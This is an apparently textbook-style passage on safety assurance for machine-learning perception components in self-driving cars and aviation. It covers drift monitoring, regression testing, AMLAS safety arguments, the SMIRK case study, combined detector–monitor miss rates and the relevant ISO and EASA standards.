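Indicators can also mislead. If hard braking falls by a tenth, the cars may be planning further ahead, or they may be failing to brake for people they haven't detected. Someone has to watch a sample of the recordings to find out which.

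Even without an update, the failure rate can rise as conditions change. If a detector misses 1 person in 1,000 at night and 1 in 20,000 by day, its overall miss rate rises by 28% when the share of night-time encounters goes from 30% to 40%. The team can detect this shift from ordinary logs of time, place and weather, without labelling any images.

The alarm threshold should depend on the effect on safety rather than on a standard statistical test. If the share of encounters at night rose from 30% to 30.2% in a sample of a million, a test would flag the change because it is more than four standard errors, but the miss rate would rise by less than 1%.

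Changes that nobody thought to log, like the repainted crossings, are harder to find. One way to detect them is to label a random sample of encounters every week and count the misses. If the normal miss rate is 0.1%, a sample of 20,000 contains about 20 misses, and an alarm set at 30 would detect a doubling 95% of the time. With a sample of 2,000, which contains about two misses, an alarm set at six would have a similar false alarm rate but detect a doubling only 21% of the time. Most teams will have to use smaller samples and add encounters that look suspicious, for instance because lidar detected something the camera missed.

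### From one event to a fix

When the team receives a report of an event, it has to decide how urgent the event is before it knows the cause. NHTSA's questions to Waymo in December 2025 make a good checklist. The agency asked how Waymo learned of each incident, which software version the car had, and whether the car was within its operational design domain or in a degraded state. It also asked what part remote assistance played, whether Waymo took any cars off the road, and what it did before returning them to service.

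The team should next estimate how much harm the fault could do before it is fixed. If the fault causes two events a week and the fix will take eight weeks, the team should expect 16 more events. If 1 in 100 events would injure someone, there is a 15% chance of at least one injury. That risk makes it easy to justify restricting the service until the fix is ready. The team should estimate the event rate by searching the whole fleet's recordings, since the first reported case is rarely the only one.

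Once engineers have a fix, they turn the event into regression tests, which check that an old fault has not come back. As well as replaying the original recording, the team should vary the bus's position, the lights, the car's approach and the traffic behind it, because a small change in timing may be enough to avoid that one failure. It should keep some of these variations from the developers. It should also test for the harmful behaviour in general, which for school buses means checking that the car stays stopped, whichever part of the software might make it move.

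Regression tests for an update should also cover old behaviour, because an update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce a new fault. Suppose a team runs the old and new releases on the same 10,000 simulated bus encounters, and the old one fails 20 while the new one fails 15. If the new release fixes 15 of the old failures but fails in 10 encounters that the old one handled, the team needs to examine those 10 before release.

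### Which evidence survives an update

Repeating every test for every update would take so long that companies would delay urgent fixes, but assuming that all the old results still hold would be worse. The team therefore has to trace what each change can affect to decide which tests to repeat. The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
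|---|---|---|
| New streets or hours | Results for conditions that also occur there | Tests of any conditions that are new or more frequent |
| Different confidence threshold in the detector | Checks on the training data | Miss and false-alarm rates, and closed-loop tests |
| Retrained detector | Requirements, test scenarios and checks on unchanged data | All results for the detector and its monitor, and closed-loop tests |
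| New method of predicting other road users | The detector's miss rate | Closed-loop tests of every behaviour that uses the predictions |
| New camera | Requirements and scenario descriptions | Training data, perception results, monitor thresholds and the check on the simulator |

Waymo's August release belongs in the fourth row. Nothing in the recall report indicates that the cars had become worse at detecting buses, so a tester who repeated only the perception tests might have found nothing wrong. The features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles were not new. A tester would have needed a list of the behaviours that depend on prediction to see that school buses might be affected, because a list of changed files would have shown only that prediction had changed.

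The team can check such a list by running the old and new releases on the same recorded drives. If the detector's outputs are identical on the car's hardware, its measured miss rate still applies. If the planner's decision changes from waiting to moving in 3 out of 10,000 encounters, the engineers should review those three recordings first.

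## Building the safety argument from the evidence

A team needs to know what each test was meant to show to decide which tests to repeat after an update. A safety argument records this by linking every test result to a statement about safety, so that an independent assessor can follow the reasoning and object to it.

### Claims, evidence, context and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1 in 5,000 pedestrian encounters". The evidence for it might be a test of 15,000 encounters without a miss. The context is what the claim applies to, such as one frozen model on one type of computer in three named towns. An assumption is something the claim depends on but the team hasn't shown, for example that the cars will meet the same mix of pedestrians in service as in the test.

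No single test can support a claim as broad as "the car is acceptably safe", so engineers divide it into narrower claims until each has its own evidence. Many draw the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows. Paterson and colleagues explain that the notation also has boxes for the strategy engineers use to divide a claim and for the justification of that strategy.

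A claim holds only while its context and assumptions do, so a test in three towns wouldn't support the claim in a fourth. Engineers reuse whole arguments as templates with blanks to fill in. Reuse spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

### AMLAS in six stages

AMLAS, the method by Hawkins and colleagues, provides such a template for each of its six stages. The table shows which phase of testing supplies the evidence for each stage's claim.

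| Stage | What the team does | Claim | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the component's role and the safety requirements it has to meet | The component meets these requirements in its stated environment | All the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for the model | The measurable requirements capture the original ones | Expert review and simulation before training |
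| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the three data sets | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Training-time testing |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidates and selects one | The developers built the model soundly, and it passes their own tests | Training-time testing |
| 5. Verification | Tests the frozen model independently | The model meets each requirement on inputs its developers never used | Offline testing |
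| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the vehicle, tests it there and monitors it | The component still meets its requirements in the real system | Offline testing, then online validation |

Two arguments support the top claim: a development argument about the model, which covers stages 2 to 5, and a deployment argument about the component in its vehicle, which covers stage 6. The deployment argument needs its own evidence because the installed model may differ from the tested one. In Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

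In stage 5, a team may support a requirement with tests, a formal proof or both. If it uses tests, it must also argue that the test computer and surroundings resemble the real ones. If it uses a proof, it must also argue that the mathematical model matches the actual network. Both claims are easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues' 2021 guidance includes them in its template but doesn't develop them, so the team has to work out how to support them.

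The deployment argument is weakest on the day of release, because nobody has yet observed the component in service. Before release, the team can show that the component works in the test vehicle and that the monitor and fallback respond correctly, but not that the component behaves acceptably in service. The team should mark that last claim as open in the argument and state when the first results are due.

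Hawkins and colleagues state explicitly that AMLAS also assumes the safety requirements given to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to support this assumption, which can be wrong. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps doctors to diagnose prostate cancer. Use in clinics revealed that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that the original analysis had missed. No test against the original requirements would have exposed this, and the team had to go back to the hazard analysis.

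### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system built by a Swedish research project, is a useful exception because its software, data and complete AMLAS argument are public. It runs only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the monitor accepts the image.

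The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety argument draws on 34 documents and data sets.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for something harmless, which could be fatal too, and the driver can't prevent that. The monitor is meant to guard against the second hazard. The team tested it with simple shapes, such as cubes and pyramids, that the network might mistake for people.

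Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests on 208,884 images. The table gives the main requirements and results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
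| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the network's performance because the percentages are shares of all images, including nearly 6,000 with no pedestrian. Of the images that showed a pedestrian, the network identified 99.9% on its own and 98.0% with the monitor. The 93% limit comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. The team checked that SMIRK could meet it but didn't derive it from a limit on either hazard.

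The monitor worked as the team intended. The network alone made too many false detections, but with the monitor added, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the network had found but drawn inaccurate bounding boxes around, so braking for them would have been correct.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image runs, whereas the published results compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3%. One of these limits is presumably a mistake, and the verdict depends on which. If the written requirement is right, the network fails on false detections without the monitor and on repeated misses with it, so neither version passes.

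### What the monitor cost

Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent.

Most of the misses that the monitor added involved one of the three human figures in the verification data. Over all distances, it added 13 misses for the businesswoman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the male construction worker. The three figures appear about equally often, so the miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres must be around 9%. This is above the 7% limit, although the average for the three figures is 3.2%.

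The likely cause is that the monitor learned what pedestrians look like from three adults in casual and business clothes, so it treats a man in work clothes as unusual. The developers' own test data didn't reveal the problem, because the two figures in them also wore casual and business clothes, and the monitor added only 20 misses within 80 metres on those data. The independent verification data served their purpose by exposing the problem, but the safety argument didn't use this finding.

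Counting images may also understate the harm. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever the later images show. Wrongly rejecting a person in one image can therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for them at all.

The whole-system tests looked better. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in every one. Two still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also passed the 25 repeats with slightly altered numbers, and it never braked for a simple shape. But the construction worker appeared in only four scenarios and their four repeats. If the monitor had a 9% chance of rejecting him each time, SMIRK would still pass all eight tests about half the time.

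The researchers acknowledge other limits. They say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they haven't systematically analysed how the argument would carry over to one. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, which exposed the network to very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. Every human figure has the same radar signature, and the simple shapes share another. The monitor is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture.

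### Turning gaps into assumptions

Each phase leaves gaps, which a team can record as assumptions to check in a later phase. In the construction worker example, the developers had trained the monitor on three adults. They could have recorded the assumption that it accepts people in other kinds of clothing, and the verification engineers would then have known to report the result for such clothing separately.

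An assumption is useful only if someone is responsible for it and a measurable event triggers a response agreed beforehand. The example below is for the pedestrian detector at the crossing.

| Gap | Assumption | Owner | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training images show few people with umbrellas at night | The detector finds these people too | Head of verification | Any miss in 300 offline encounters with umbrellas at night | Reject the model, collect more images and retrain |
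| Offline tests covered fog only down to 100 m visibility | The car does not drive in thicker fog | Engineer responsible for the runtime monitor | Estimated visibility stays below 120 m for two seconds | Slow down and hand over to the driver |
| Only 10% of the test encounters were at night | Night-time encounters stay at about 10% in service | Fleet safety manager | The share exceeds 13% in any week | Recalculate the miss rate and restrict night driving if necessary |

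Offline testing has to check the first assumption, a runtime monitor the second and field monitoring the third. The triggers are set to go off before a limit is reached. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 20,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. Its overall miss rate is 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ when 10% of encounters are at night, and it reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when that share rises to about 16%. An alarm at 13% therefore gives the manager time to respond.

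The 2021 version of AMLAS already asked teams to monitor key assumptions in operation, and gave the example of a car that hands over to the driver when the light fades. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues add a deployment assumptions log, which covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to meet. They recommend two kinds of monitoring. One checks the component against its requirements while it runs. The other, which they call "offline" although it takes place after release, looks for wider changes that make the requirements out of date.

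The log can't include an assumption that nobody noticed. In the school-bus case, Waymo would have needed to record the assumption that its new prediction method left the cars' behaviour around priority vehicles unchanged. Reviewers can help find such assumptions by asking what would make the evidence for each claim misleading.

### Adding up the evidence

A safety argument usually ends in a judgement, and some researchers have tried to replace part of it with a calculation. Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine robustness tests with an operational profile, which is an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. They then test the model within each cell and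 calculate

failure rate = Σ OPᵢ · λᵢ

where OPᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. This is close to Pai's formula, with cells in place of single inputs. It makes robustness tests more useful for a safety argument, because a weakness counts in proportion to how often the vehicle will encounter it.

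The difficulty is the cells that nobody has tested. Suppose the tested cells cover 99.9% of operation and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs there. If the team cautiously assumes that the model fails on every input in the remaining 0.1%, then

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

The untested thousandth accounts for more than 90% of the estimated failure rate, so more tests in the cells already tested would barely change the estimate. The team could assume a lower failure rate for the untested cells, but the estimate would then depend mainly on that assumption.

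The problem is worse for images, because a camera picture has hundreds of thousands of values and nobody can list all the cells or estimate how often each occurs. Dong and colleagues compress images into far fewer variables and sample the cells, which adds assumptions about the compression. The cell-based method suits components with a few physical inputs. For a pedestrian detector, its main benefit may be that the team has to write down an operational profile and identify the parts it hasn't tested.

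Another approach is to attach a degree of confidence to each claim, which shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If an argument needs five claims to be true and the team is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. However, the confidence figures are often guesses. A test can support 95% confidence in a miss rate, but no similar calculation exists for a claim such as "the hazard analysis is complete".

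### Why miss rates don't multiply

Safety arguments often multiply a detector's miss rate by its monitor's miss rate, because the result is so attractive. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 error in 50, both fail together only once in 50,000 encounters, provided the monitor is as good at catching the detector's actual errors as it was in the test that produced its miss rate. Without that condition, the calculation is incorrect.

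Suppose 1% of encounters happen in low sun, where the detector and the monitor both do badly. The testers measured the monitor by deleting pedestrians from the detector's output in randomly chosen encounters and counting how often the monitor failed to raise an alarm.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Detector misses the person | Monitor misses the error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 99% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% |
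| Low sun | 1% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.11% | 1.9% | 0.09% |

Multiplying the overall rates gives about 0.002%, or 1 encounter in 48,000. The correct calculation multiplies the rates within each condition first and then takes the weighted average:

0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0009

Both therefore fail in about 1 encounter in 1,100, which is 43 times as often as in the first calculation. The component meets a limit of 1 in 5,000 by the first calculation but not by the second.

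The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the detector has failed)

In the example, the last term is 82% because most of the detector's real errors occur in low sun. The testers measured 1.9% because they placed their artificial errors mostly in ordinary light. To get the right figure, they need to test the monitor on encounters where the detector really failed.

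The formula also assumes that the monitor can detect pedestrians that the network misses. SMIRK's monitor can't, because it only examines objects that the network has already classified as pedestrians. It can also reject correct detections, so its errors add to the network's. The network's 210 misses and the monitor's 2,762 wrong rejections make up the total of 2,972. Before combining any rates, a team should therefore work out what the vehicle does when the model is wrong, when the monitor is wrong and when both are.

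### The case against safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers look for ways a system can be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking close to a very hot pipe. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as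 paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

SMIRK shows a much milder form of the same tendency. The researchers had no service to sell and published everything, yet they reported a pass against a limit that differs from their written requirement. They also explained the relatively poor results for children but not the monitor's worse effect on the construction worker. One would expect such oversights from people checking whether their system passed.

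Defenders of safety cases offer several remedies, usually review by people who are independent of the developers. This helps, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without examining it properly. Reviewers need enough time, access to the raw results and the authority to refuse approval.

A second remedy is to include the evidence against the argument. For each important claim, the team lists the results that count against it, then either explains why the claim still holds or narrows it. For SMIRK, the team would list the misses for the construction worker beside the claim that the component identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance. That claim would then have to exclude people in work clothes until someone had fixed the monitor. Haddon-Cave made a related proposal, to rename safety cases "risk cases"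 so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating self-driving products, requires a safety case and adds safety performance indicators, each a measurement with a threshold that the team ties to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold in service, the claim is in doubt, and the team has to correct the vehicle or the argument. Suppose a company claims that its detector misses fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters and labels a random sample of 20,000 encounters every week. A detector exactly at the limit would average four misses a week and have nine or more in only 2% of weeks, so nine is a reasonable threshold.

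These indicators differ from ordinary fleet statistics because each is linked to a claim. A rise in hard braking may mean many things, but nine misses in the sample are direct evidence against a written claim that the company used to justify its release. The link also makes confirmation bias harder to sustain, because evidence keeps arriving after the company has stopped looking for it. It doesn't remove the bias, since the company still chooses the claims and thresholds.

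Leveson's criticism is a good reason to distrust a safety case that only its authors have read, but a weaker reason to do without one. A written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. Anyone can find the mismatch in SMIRK's limits because the requirement and the result are both published. Readers could not have found it in a list of passed tests with no stated claims. Safety arguments also work well with hazard analysis, which the team uses to look for dangers before recording in the argument what it did about them.

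### What standards and regulators ask for

Two ISO documents matter most for cars. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. They overlap little, so a team would use the first to build the safety argument for a pedestrian detector and the second to fit that argument into the one for the whole car.

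EASA has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) to respond to the EU's AI Act and maintain aviation's current level of safety. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, have been drafting a joint development standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The EASA row below reflects the framework EASA presented to aviation authorities in September 2026.

| Document | Training-time testing | Offline testing | Online validation |
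|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety requirements for the data, and checks on the data sets throughout their life | Tests of the AI system against its safety requirements, and analysis of what causes its errors | Monitoring in the field and reassessment when problems or changes occur |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Little that is specific to training | Tests of the whole driving system, in simulation and in real vehicles | Monitoring of safety after release |
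| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and the framework behind it | Controls on how the team selects and labels data, and on whether they are representative | Evidence of performance and robustness in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, linked to the safety assessment | Detection of falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Requirements for the data and a controlled training process | Verification of the trained model, and again after installation on the target hardware | Little, because the draft concentrates on development |

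None of these documents gives a miss rate that every detector must meet. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system, so a team has to derive its own limit from a hazard analysis, as Pai did for the No Entry signs.

EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does if people rely on that output for safety without such a check. By this logic, a program that labels training images would need qualification if its labels went into the data set unchecked, but might not if people independently checked every one.

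The two ISO documents are available now, while the EASA proposal is still some way from becoming binding. EASA published it in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to them in September 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. A second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also reports. Until then, an applicant can't tell exactly how the requirements will apply to a particular aircraft system.

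The joint standard has also taken a long time. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA listed the standard as work in progress and said it would use the result to complete its own guidance on how to comply. Applicants should treat the draft's objectives as provisional and agree with the authority on which version to follow. In the meantime, EASA says that applicants can use the concept paper to prepare for approval, but that it isn't definitive guidance and following it doesn't guarantee approval. A proposed new issue of the paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

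That new issue adds reinforcement learning, but a planner can learn in a simulator and stop before release, so the addition doesn't mean a system may keep learning in flight. Under the 2024 paper's limit to frozen models, an airline can still collect images in service, and the manufacturer can use them to train a better model on the ground. The manufacturer then has to update the safety argument before the new model replaces the old one.
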